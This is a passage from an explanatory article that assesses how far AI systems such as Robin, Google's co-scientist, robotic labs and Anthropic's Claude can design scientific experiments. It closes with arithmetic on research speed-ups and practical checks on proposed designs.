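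One of the five, a compound called Y-27632 that blocks the enzyme ROCK, increased phagocytosis. The papers Robin had processed included one in which the same compound had this effect on retinal cells from human donors, so the result mainly confirmed earlier work.

Robin next proposed measuring the activity of every gene in cells treated with Y-27632. The researchers did so, and Finch found that the gene ABCA1, which helps cells pump out fats, was three times as active. The experiment was a natural follow-up, but Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that it could not show whether Y-27632 itself activates the gene or whether anything that increases phagocytosis would do the same.

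In a second round, the researchers tested ten more of Robin's suggestions. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan use to treat glaucoma. Finch calculated that it raised phagocytosis to 7.5 times the level with the solvent alone, while a human analysis of the same data found 1.75 times. Both results suggest that ripasudil works in this test. The human analyst also subtracted the background signal, but the researchers describe that signal as minimal, so the subtraction doesn't seem to explain the gap between the two results.

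It is also unclear whether ripasudil is better than Y-27632, because the researchers tested each drug at the highest concentration they found in the literature, which was 100 micromolar for ripasudil and only 20 for Y-27632. They concede that a proper comparison would need several doses. They also didn't test drugs chosen at random or by experts, so the results don't show how much Robin's selection improved the odds of success.

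According to Ghareeb and colleagues, nobody had proposed treating dry macular degeneration by using ROCK inhibitors' effect on phagocytosis, though others had suggested the drugs for the wet form. Robin's contribution was to connect findings already in the literature. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Robin's makers said this was not yet a "move-37" moment, a reference to AlphaGo's famous unconventional move.

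A later update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes a more surprising proposal in the *Nature* version. Robin suggested increasing phagocytosis by altering the cells' daily rhythm with KL001, an experimental drug that nobody has given to people. The *Nature* paper also reports tests on cells from human donors, which are better evidence than tests on a laboratory cell line. But neither ripasudil nor KL001 has yet been shown to help a patient with the disease.

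People chose the disease, replaced a key material in the test, and wrote a workflow that always looks for a cell test first and drugs second, so Rodriques and colleagues go too far when they call the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven". Robin did save a lot of reading. The team estimates that it cut the time needed to get ready for an experiment from more than 300 hours to less than two, according to the American Association for Cancer Research's article *Eye on AI* (2026).

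Kosmos, a later system from a company that grew out of FutureHouse, spends hours alternating between analyzing a dataset that people supply and reading papers. It can produce new hypotheses, but it doesn't run laboratory experiments, so its findings provide little evidence about whether AI can design them.

### Google's co-scientist

The other system in *Nature* that week was Google's Co-Scientist, which uses the language model Gemini 2.0. A researcher gives it a goal in words. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes how some agents propose hypotheses, others criticise them, and a ranking agent compares them in a tournament of simulated debates. Another agent combines and refines the winning hypotheses, and the cycle repeats. The system produces a research proposal, and people decide what to do with it.

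Google researchers asked an AI system for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Experts picked the most promising suggestions, and three of the five drugs tested were active against leukaemia cells in the laboratory, AACR reports.

Whether three out of five is impressive depends on what fraction of plausible candidates would pass the same test. If one in ten would pass, a random choice of five would include at least three successes less than 1% of the time. If one in three would pass, this would happen about 21% of the time. Testing some randomly chosen cancer drugs alongside the five would have shown which rate is closer to the truth. The success rate also partly reflects the experts' selection.

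A study of liver fibrosis, the scarring that follows long-term liver damage, does compare the AI's proposals with a human's. In *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked the co-scientist how epigenomic changes might contribute to scarring. These chemical changes affect which genes are active without altering the DNA sequence. The co-scientist proposed blocking three kinds of protein involved in such changes. Gary Peltz, one of the researchers, read the literature and chose two others.

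The team tested all five targets in liver organoids, tiny clumps of human liver tissue that it grows from stem cells. The organoids form scar tissue when they receive a protein called TGFβ, and a fluorescent marker shows which cells are producing collagen, the main material of scars. The results were:

| Target | Who chose it | Effect of blocking it |
|---|---|---|
| HDAC | Co-scientist | Less scarring |
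| BRD4 | Co-scientist | Less scarring, with all three drugs tested |
| DNMT1 | Co-scientist | No reduction, and toxic to cells |
| EZH2 | Peltz | No reduction |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | No reduction |

The co-scientist did better, but five targets are too few to show that it is generally better at choosing. If two of the five would have worked regardless of who chose them, there is a 30% chance that both would be among the co-scientist's three. Peltz was also just one person, and his choices were reasonable, because drugs that block EZH2 had already reduced liver scarring in two kinds of mouse experiment.

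The researchers contributed much of the design themselves. A drug that killed the cells would also stop them producing collagen, so the researchers stained the cell nuclei to measure toxicity at the same time. They also included three drugs already known to reduce scarring, which showed that the organoids could detect a real effect. The co-scientist suggested blocking its targets with drugs and measuring gene activity in single cells, both standard methods.

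The findings were useful but not entirely new. One successful drug, vorinostat, is already an approved cancer treatment, which would make it easier to test in patients. It reduced TGFβ-induced changes in DNA packaging by 91%. But BRD4 was already a known target from the 2015 paper *BRD4 is a novel therapeutic target for liver fibrosis*, by Ding, Hah and colleagues.

In a third study, the co-scientist proposed a mechanism by which bacteria exchange genes, and it matched a result that a laboratory had obtained but not yet published. This is good evidence that the system can form a correct hypothesis without copying the answer from a paper, but it doesn't show whether the system can design experiments, because people had already designed and run the experiments.

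### Robot-run tests on yeast

Robin and the co-scientist relied on people to do the laboratory work, but a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden uses robots for most of it. It is built on Eve, the successor to the robot scientist Adam. King's group designed Eve to search for drugs. According to *Genesis* (2024), Eve's most significant discovery was that triclosan, an antimicrobial used in toothpaste, blocks an enzyme in malaria parasites.

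In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) used Eve to study a different subject, how nutrients affect yeast under stress. Two programs, rather than a language model, generated the hypotheses. The first searched about 60,000 facts about yeast for patterns, such as a group of strains that each lack one gene and tolerate lithium poorly. The second looked for links between these patterns and the levels of amino acids inside the cells. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, including one that extra arginine would help yeast survive lithium.

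For each of several amino acids, the system selected the hypothesis with the strongest statistical link. GPT-4o then wrote several experimental plans, a second agent picked the best, and a third turned it into instructions for the robots. The robots grew yeast for 20 hours with and without the stress and the added nutrient. They recorded growth and then prepared the cells for a mass spectrometer, which measured whether the added nutrient had accumulated inside them.

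People prepared the stock solutions, occasionally moved plates between machines, transferred files between computers that weren't networked, and checked each plan for safety. They had also decided that every experiment would include one nutrient, one stress and one control.

The system evaluated nine hypotheses. The percentages below show how much each additional millimole per litre of the nutrient changed growth under stress:

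| Added nutrient | Stress | Predicted effect | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | Less growth | Less growth (−19.0%) |
| Glutamate | Spermine | Less growth | Less growth (−4.6%) |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | Less growth | More growth (+9.5%) |
| Glutamine | Acetic acid | More growth | Less growth (−4.3%) |
| Lysine | Concentrated sugar | Less growth | More growth (+8.9%) |
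| Arginine | Lithium | More growth | No clear effect |
| Proline | Lactic acid | More growth | No clear effect |
| Aminoadipate | Formic acid | More growth | More growth (+7%) |
| Proline | Formic acid | Less growth | No clear effect |

Three of the nine predictions were correct. The first seven came directly from the original list. Five of those seven experiments showed a clear effect, and two of the five effects were in the predicted direction. Guessing the direction at random would do about as well, though five results are too few to judge the method.

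One likely reason is hidden common causes. The hypotheses came from yeast strains that were missing a gene and had both an unusual amino acid level and an unusual response to stress. The missing gene might cause both, in which case changing the amino acid level would not affect the response. Adding the amino acid to normal yeast is a sensible way to test this, and several of the hypotheses failed that test.

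Adding glutamate to yeast under spermine stress reduced growth as predicted, but measurements inside the cells showed no clear rise in glutamate. The intervention therefore failed to control the variable in the hypothesis, and the prediction may have been right for the wrong reason. Measuring growth alone would not have revealed this problem. Brunnsåker and colleagues suspect that the cells converted the glutamate into something else that reduced growth.

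### Controls that weren't neutral

The Chalmers system also chose its own negative controls. For each hypothesis, it picked an amino acid that had no statistical link to the pattern in question, on the assumption that adding it would do little. But in all seven initial experiments, the control amino acid had a statistically significant effect on growth.

The most extreme case was the experiment with formic acid. Alanine, the control, increased growth by 486% at 10 millimoles per litre and almost cancelled out the stress. The same amount of glutamate, the substance being tested, would have increased growth by roughly 150%, judging by the figure in the table. Nobody had predicted that the control would have the larger effect.

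These results support the view of the study's senior researcher, King, that statistics alone can't identify the right control. Amino acids are nutrients, so adding almost any of them may change how yeast grows. The controls still helped, because they exposed effects that weren't specific to the amino acid being tested. But if apparently neutral substances affect growth so often, random pairs of nutrients and stresses would probably produce many significant results too. The study didn't test random pairs, so its results can't be used to judge how much the 1,933 hypotheses improved on them.

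After its prediction about glutamate and formic acid failed, the system searched the measurements from that experiment for substances whose levels correlated with better growth. It chose the highest-ranked one that the laboratory had in stock, aminoadipate, and this appeared to protect yeast from formic acid. Brunnsåker and colleagues describe this as the first report of the effect.

However, aminoadipate and formic acid are each highly toxic to yeast, which makes the result hard to interpret. The researchers assumed that independent effects multiply. If each substance alone cut growth to 20% of normal, both together should cut it to 4%. But if the measured growth could not fall below 8%, yeast given both would seem to grow twice as well as expected, even though neither substance gave any protection. The researchers acknowledge that this saturation effect may have influenced the result. Testing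 lower doses, at which yeast still grows fairly well, would be a good way to check.

The final hypothesis, about proline and formic acid, didn't need a new experiment. Proline had served as the control in the aminoadipate test, so the database already contained the relevant measurements, and they didn't support the prediction. Recording every control and failed test in a searchable form saved a day of robot time.

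These discoveries are new to the literature but small, and a biologist can make sense of them afterwards. For example, caffeine and arginine probably interact because caffeine inhibits a set of proteins that controls yeast growth, and arginine is closely linked to the same proteins.

### GPT-5 in an automated laboratory

Running many more experiments doesn't necessarily mean running more ambitious ones. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced that GPT-5 had directed experiments in Ginkgo's automated laboratory. The task was cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the protein-making machinery of cells in a test tube, without living cells. Researchers use the method to make proteins quickly, but the ingredients are expensive.

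GPT-5 proposed mixtures, the laboratory's machines prepared them and measured the output, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. R&D World reports that the system ran 36,000 experiments over six months, or about 200 a day. The target was a green fluorescent protein that researchers often use as a benchmark. It suits automation because a machine can measure how much there is by how brightly it glows.

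The cost of the reaction's components fell to $422 per gram of protein, about 40% below the previous record of $698, according to SynBioBeta. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the amount of protein per litre also rose by 27%.

GPT-5 succeeded here at tuning conditions. People had chosen the protein, the reaction and the measure of success, and the model looked for better combinations of ingredients. It may have used its knowledge of biochemistry to pick promising combinations, and it also wrote explanations for the results. But its experiments were designed to lower a cost, not to find out why one mixture works better than another.

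Comparison with an earlier record also can't show how much GPT-5 contributed, because some of the improvement may simply come from trying 36,000 reactions. A better test would be to run an ordinary optimisation program, and perhaps a random search, in the same laboratory with the same number of reactions.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that iteration is the bottleneck in much of the life sciences. That fits problems like cell-free protein synthesis, where everyone already agrees on what to measure, but it fits Meselson and Stahl's work on DNA less well because they first had to invent a way to measure.

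### What the machines still need people for

Turning an idea into a working experiment requires many practical decisions. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) lists some of them, including the samples, reagents, device actions, quality checks and measurements, all of which have to work on real instruments. Robin only outlines an experiment, and a biologist has to turn the outline into a protocol.

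The A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, has automated most of these steps for one type of experiment. Sisson (2026) describes a night there in the Scientific American article *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*. Robots mix powders, bake them in ovens and scan the products with X-rays, and an AI agent uses the results to propose the next round. The laboratory runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher.

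The automated laboratory stops when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, because the robots can't always recover by themselves. A graduate student then gets a message, often in the middle of the night, and tries to fix the problem from bed using the laboratory's cameras. Commercial equipment is also designed for human operators. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so the robots could press its start button.

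People also do work that is harder to automate. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, and his team improve the machines, choose the research direction and decide which questions are worth testing. In Wik (2026), *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, King says of the yeast system that people remain essential for setting priorities, judging the wider significance of results and overseeing the ethics.

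Better robots could eventually eliminate the jammed racks and plate transfers. Checking whether a surprising result is real is a different kind of task, and the A-Lab's first major paper showed what can happen when a laboratory automates that too.

### The A-Lab's disputed materials

In 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Calculations had predicted the compounds would be stable. Software proposed recipes based on published ones, robots followed them, and more software identified the products from their X-ray patterns.

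A crystal scatters X-rays at particular angles, so each material produces a characteristic pattern of peaks. The software checked the sample's pattern for the predicted material and estimated how much of the sample was that material. If there was too little, the system tried another recipe.

Other chemists soon disputed the results. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the products one by one and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They found that the automatic analysis of the X-ray patterns was unreliable, and argued that many of the products were probably known materials whose atoms were less ordered than the calculations assumed.

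Suppose a predicted crystal contains two metals that each occupy their own positions in a regular pattern. In a known material with the same ingredients, the metals might share those positions at random. The two crystals can produce nearly the same strong diffraction peaks, but the ordered one should also produce some extra, weaker peaks. A program that compares the data with only the ordered version may match the strong peaks and report a new material, even though the extra peaks are missing.

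Such a program works in an open hypothesis space, and it can't tell from the strong peaks that an explanation is missing. The absence of the weaker peaks could reveal this. The A-Lab's data may already have contained that evidence, so the mistake was in the analysis as well as the design.

The A-Lab's speed made the mistake more serious. When the system wrongly records a success, it moves on to the next material, so it never runs the experiment that would expose the error. Running the same procedure on more targets would only have added more doubtful materials to the list. The time would have been better spent on a second measurement sensitive to the arrangement of the atoms, or on having a chemist inspect each pattern.

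Ceder replied by accepting that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns more accurately, but he defended the paper as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. That is a reasonable defence of the robots' performance, since they made dozens of samples with little help, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the materials were new. Sisson reports that *Nature* later corrected the paper, after the outside researchers had questioned both the novelty of the materials and the evidence for them.

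Robin's two estimates for ripasudil are a milder example of the same risk. A person had analysed the data separately and the researchers reported both figures, so readers can see the disagreement. In a fully automatic loop, the 7.5-fold figure would have gone straight into the next round of decisions.

### Where the cases fall on the four levels

In all these projects the AI made real choices, but mostly at the two lower levels of design:

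| Case | What the AI chose | What people supplied | Level of design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | Mixtures of ingredients | The goal, the protein and the measurement | Choosing settings |
| A-Lab | Recipes for given materials | The targets and the X-ray test | Choosing settings |
| Chalmers yeast system | Nutrients, stresses, controls and doses | The form of every experiment | Choosing from listed experiments |
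| Co-scientist, leukaemia | Candidate drugs | The final selection and the cell tests | Choosing from listed experiments |
| Co-scientist, liver fibrosis | Three targets and some standard measurements | The organoids and the controls | Choosing from listed experiments |
| Robin | A cell test, drugs and a follow-up | The disease, the workflow and a change to the test | Choosing from listed experiments |

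Robin is the hardest to classify. It had to compile its own list of tests from the literature before choosing, as Lee and Yang did, which is harder than picking from a ready-made list. But biologists already knew how to do every test on Robin's list, and the drugs already existed.

The clearest laboratory success from arranging known parts in a new way came in physics, with the entanglement experiment in Nanjing. None of the biology or materials projects produced a new kind of test. The most original measurement in any of them probably used the liver organoid whose collagen-producing cells glow, but Peltz's laboratory had developed that organoid before it asked the co-scientist for ideas.

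## What does this mean for AI research assistants?

In machine-learning research, an experiment is a program that trains or tests a model. An AI agent can write the program, run it and read the result, often within hours, without handling lab equipment or physical samples. If AI systems can take over experiment design in any field, they should do so early in this one. The companies that build these systems have begun to measure how far this has progressed.

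### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, a 2024 system, was an early attempt to automate a whole machine-learning study, from idea to finished paper. For each topic, it needed a working program written by a person as a template, which it then changed one step at a time. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) found in *The AI Scientist-v2* that this approach often led to short-sighted experiments. The successor they built at the company Sakana AI and several universities needs no template.

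In the new version, a language model first writes something like a short grant proposal and searches the literature to check whether the idea is new. The system then runs experiments in four stages: it gets a minimal version working, tunes its settings, runs the main experiments, and runs ablations, which remove parts of the method one at a time to see which matter.

Within each stage, the experiments form a tree. Each branch is a plan and a Python program to carry it out. If the program crashes or its charts are misleading, the system marks that branch as buggy. It then extends several branches in parallel. For each, it sometimes picks a buggy branch to repair, and otherwise picks the one a language model rates highest on performance, how training progressed and the quality of the charts. At the end of a stage, it repeats the best experiment with different random seeds (starting points for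 the program's random choices) to see how much the result varies.

This is closer to Bayesian optimisation than to Lindley's measure. The search favours experiments that performed well, which suits someone trying to improve a method, but no step calculates which experiment would best separate two explanations of a result. The ablations come closest, since removing a component tests whether it caused the result. One rule even works against choosing experiments for what they would reveal. If the main experiments finish much sooner than planned, the system suggests making them more complex, although a quick experiment may have answered the question.

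The researchers submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One received an average score of 6.33, roughly in the top 45% of submissions, and the organisers would have accepted it if people had written it. The paper was about whether a certain training penalty helps neural networks combine familiar pieces in new ways. On made-up arithmetic problems, the penalty did not significantly improve performance and sometimes worsened it.

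The reviewers liked the clear report of a negative result, but they found too little explanation of why the penalty should have worked. Yamada and colleagues also noticed a possible overlap between the training and test data. Such an overlap could have let a network answer test problems from memory, in which case the experiment would not have measured what it was meant to. Both are design weaknesses that better code would not have fixed.

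### How much research does AI lead?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work that Claude led. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may share Claude's blind spots. It also covers all research and development, so it doesn't show how many of the experiments Claude chose.

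Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which covers the months up to May 2026, separates choosing experiments from carrying them out. It reports that Claude could already match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing goals. In one standard test, a model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. In this test, someone else has chosen the goal and the measure of success, and each attempt produces a result almost at once.

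In another project, Claude did more of the experiment design. Claude agents had to propose hypotheses, test them and share their findings on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

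The agents designed every experiment themselves, which is evidence that they can do more than follow instructions. But they worked roughly ten times as many hours as the two researchers would in an ordinary week, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and with a scoring rule an agent can try many experiments and keep what works, even if most of its choices are poor.

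OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers now run more experiments than before, but people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

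### Measuring research judgement

To test whether Claude could choose a good next step, Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour during a real investigation. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%.

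With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. More importantly, Anthropic acknowledges that it selected moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the test can't show that Claude's judgement is better than a researcher's. It is better evidence of progress from one model to the next. But nobody carried out the proposed steps, and a step that sounds sensible to a judge may still fail.

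TasteVal, the benchmark on which no submission counted as "Invented", does run the experiments. A separate agent writes the code, so a model can't make up for poor choices with better programming. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models and 24 human experts the same coding agent and up to 40 hours on one processor. The most efficient model, Claude Opus 5.5, cost $282 per run on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

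Since December 2025, the computing time that the best models need to reach a given score on TasteVal has halved about every three months. The quality of their final results, ignoring computing time, has doubled only about every 15 months. So the models have quickly become more efficient at reaching results that experts can also reach, but have been slower to improve on them.

They also depend on having a clear score to aim for. For four of the eight tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, which is closer to real research. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency on those tasks fell from about 1.1 times that of the experts to about 0.5 times. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison favors the experts, who had seen the score. Still, a drop is what one would expect, since a researcher without a score has to invent a measurement first.

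People and models also dealt with noise differently. In the strongest human runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the expert first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than this variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually made one change at a time.

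A researcher who can predict a result may not need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this skill on 1,173 experiments by giving models each experiment's description and the earlier results from the same run, then asking them to predict the new score. The models' errors are now about halfway between the error from guessing that the score will stay the same and the lowest error that random variation allows. This is accurate enough to help discard weak experiments, but researchers still have to run many experiments to learn their results.

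Predicting which of two ideas will work better is an easier version of the task. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training fairly small models (8 billion parameters) to do this. The training data come from papers on public leaderboards, so even the losing idea in each pair was good enough for someone to write up. A research group deciding what to run also has to recognise ideas that would fail completely, and those rarely reach a leaderboard.

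### A 100-day project

Better judgement could matter more than faster work. Suppose a project takes 100 days: 20 for planning, 10 for coding and analysis, and 70 for running 20 experiments one after another. If an AI assistant makes the planning, coding and analysis ten times faster, those 30 days shrink to three, but the experiments still take 70, so the project takes 73 days.

If the assistant also chooses experiments so well that the team needs only 13 instead of 20, the running time falls by 35%, to 45.5 days. But if it plans quickly and badly, and the team has to repeat eight of the 20 experiments because of flaws, the project takes longer than it would without AI.

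| Project | Planning, coding and analysis | Running experiments | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 30 days | 70 days | 100 days | 1.0 |
| Ten times faster planning, coding and analysis | 3 days | 70 days | 73 days | 1.4 |
| The same, with 35% less running time | 3 days | 45.5 days | 48.5 days | 2.1 |
| The same as the second row, with eight experiments repeated | 3 days | 98 days | 101 days | 1.0 |

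The general rule is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. If a share f of the time stays the same and the rest becomes s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f)/s).

Here f is 0.7, so even an assistant that planned, coded and analysed instantly could not make the project more than 1.43 times as fast. If a project instead had 80 days of planning, coding and analysis and 20 days of experiments, making the first part ten times faster would cut the total from 100 days to 28, a speed-up of 3.6. This is one reason why experience in software is a poor guide to a field like drug research.

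Two results give some indication of whether a 35% saving is realistic. On TasteVal, Opus 5.5's advantage over the experts was equivalent to saving 57% of computing time, with a margin of error from 13% to 77%, but those tasks had a clear score. In biology, Igoe and colleagues found that a calculated first choice of experiment yielded about two and a half times as much information as the best choice from simply asking a language model. But their experiments were already in a database, and more information from the first experiment doesn't translate directly into fewer days.

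Running experiments in parallel would help even more in this example. With four sets of equipment, the 20 experiments would take five rounds, or 17.5 days, and the whole project 20.5 days. But the four experiments in a round can't use one another's results. Jaffe and Sherburn make the same point about computing, where a longer run allows more rounds of learning, while more processors only allow more experiments in each round. Meselson and Stahl could not have saved much time with four centrifuges while they were still working out how to separate the DNA.

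### Do experiments set the pace?

Researchers disagree about how far this arithmetic limits what AI can do for science. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, argue that progress in biomedicine depends on tests that are slow, expensive and only partly informative. Like Bisht and colleagues, they contrast this with mathematics, where checking a candidate takes almost no effort. A biomedical system has to learn from a small number of noisy results that take days or months to arrive.

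In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan extend the argument beyond the laboratory. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on its capabilities. On this view, a faster experiment might still be delayed by ethics review, funding or sceptical colleagues. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

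By contrast, Kohli (2026), who leads Google DeepMind's science programme, argues in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* that AI removes two obstacles: the scale of what scientists are trying to understand and the slow pace at which they can test ideas. His best example is AlphaFold. Finding one protein's structure in the laboratory could take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a prediction now often replaces that work.

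This is strong evidence that prediction can relax the limit for a well-defined question. But few questions have an archive like the one AlphaFold learned from, and a new kind of measurement has none. A simulator based on known laws doesn't need an archive, but it can leave out the effect that an experiment would reveal. For example, a simulator of beta decay built in early 1956 would have left out parity violation.

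Kohli's second example shows how the delay can move to a later step. GNoME, a DeepMind system for predicting materials, proposed 2.2 million new ones and rated 380,000 of them as stable. Kohli says this was equivalent to about 800 years of scientific progress, but he accepts that laboratories must still make and test the most promising candidates. At the rate the A-Lab claimed in 2023, 41 compounds in 17 days, making all 380,000 would take more than 400 years. Chemists don't need to make them all, and the predictions save time if they help chemists pick the right few hundred.

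Evidence about the overall pace comes mostly from AI companies, where experiments are unusually quick. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of the evaluation organisation METR, calculated that such an increase still implies researchers became more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good as the old. Others at METR disagree with the modelling.

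The disagreement is partly about what the extra code is for. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half on other work, and every result needs a fixed amount of both. Even if coding became instant, they could only double their results, so they would have no use for more than twice as much code, as one commenter on Kwa's note pointed out. An eightfold increase in code therefore means either that code can replace some of the other work, for instance by testing an idea that people would once have argued about, or that much of the extra code adds little.

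Estimates of how much faster work speeds up progress also differ widely. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. Anthropic had put the necessary increase at roughly ten times what it was observing, which Redwood takes to mean about 40 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the first figure implies that about 38% of the work stays at its old speed, and the second about 49%, so a modest disagreement about how much of research consists of waiting for experiments leads to a large one about how much AI has to speed up the rest.

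Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In November, METR published an outside assessment based on about 11 weeks of internal data and staff interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier and credited much of this to AI's help, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

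These two findings are compatible. The risk report compared research with AI to the same research without it, while METR compared one year with the year before, when Anthropic may also have had fewer staff and less computing power. METR's figure also concerns clearly specified tasks. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

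Anthropic's argument for rapid progress is that breakthroughs are rare and most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Anthropic also says large-scale progress depends mostly on how fast researchers can run experiments, how many they can run at once and how soon they get results. This argument works well for machine learning, where more processors can improve all three. In biology, it supports Zitnik and colleagues, because buying more incubators doesn't make cells grow faster.

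The limit varies by field. It is weakest where the experiment can be a program or a reliable simulator exists, and strongest where each test takes months and its result has several possible explanations. Nobody seems to have measured how much choosing better experiments speeds up a complete laboratory project. That would require giving comparable teams the same question, with and without an AI choosing the experiments, and comparing how long they took to reach an answer that held up.

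### Which design tasks to delegate

Scientists can most safely hand over tasks where mistakes show up quickly. Choosing temperatures and concentrations for an existing test is a good example, as long as the scientist has picked the right quantity to optimise. An assistant can also calculate how many samples an experiment needs, or which settings would best distinguish between two models the scientist has written down. These calculations are easy to check, and people often skip them.

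AI research assistants are also useful for listing possibilities. A scientist can ask for ten other explanations of an expected result, or every control that similar papers have used, and cross out the ones that don't apply. One good suggestion may save months, which is worth the few seconds it takes to read each bad one. The list may still omit the true explanation, so it should supplement the scientist's own ideas and those of colleagues.

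AI research assistants need closer supervision when they turn a promising direction into a definite plan. Zhong and colleagues conclude that language models' research judgement is weakest at this step, rather than in finding directions to work on. The TasteVal tasks with hidden scores suggest that deciding what would count as success is also hard to delegate. Anthropic says that people are still better at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach, but that this advantage may not last.

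Zitnik and colleagues propose that scientists choose the experiments, while AI keeps checking the hypotheses against new results and records the hypothesis behind each result. This fits the evidence fairly well for expensive experiments, but having a person approve every cheap one, such as a short training run on a single processor, would probably waste more time than it saved.

### Four checks on a proposed design

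Suppose an assistant proposes testing whether a new coating makes battery cells last longer. The plan is to coat ten cells, leave ten uncoated, and count how many times each can be charged before it loses a fifth of its capacity. This plan has several problems, even though it sounds reasonable.

The scientist should first ask what else could produce the hoped-for result. If applying the coating involves heating the cells, the heat might make them last longer by removing moisture, even if the coating does nothing. It helps to have the assistant write down what each explanation predicts before anyone runs the test. Here, both explanations predict that the coated cells will last longer, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

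The controls should then test those rival explanations. Ten uncoated cells heated the same way would show what the heat does alone. Some cells should also get a coating already known to work, like the established fertiliser in the tomato trial. The scientist has to check that the controls are neutral, which the amino acids in the Chalmers yeast experiments were not.

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose the lifetimes of identical cells vary with a standard deviation of 100 charges, and the coating adds 50. With ten cells in each group and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the power is about 18%. The experiment would miss the effect more than four times out of five, and someone might wrongly conclude that the coating doesn't work. For a power of 80%, each group needs about 64 cells. If the coating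 added 100 charges, 17 per group would be enough.

An assistant can do this calculation in seconds, but it needs a realistic figure for the variation, which has to come from measurements in the same laboratory. The best human runs on TasteVal began with such a measurement. An estimate from published papers may be too low, because a single careful group may have made all the cells in one batch.

The last check is how much time a wrong answer would waste, which determines how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose the coated cells do better, but there is a 20% chance that the result is an artefact. Repeating the test with a fresh batch would take 20 days. If the next step is a 200-day project to manufacture the coating, going ahead without the repeat would waste 40 days on average, so the repeat is worthwhile if it would catch most artefacts. If the next step is another 20-day test, the average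 loss is four days, and it makes more sense to go ahead.

The opposite mistake can do even more harm. A company that wrongly drops a useful coating may never discover the error, because it stops testing the coating. An assistant that knows only the description of the test can't properly weigh the harm from each mistake, so the scientist has to tell it what will happen after each result.

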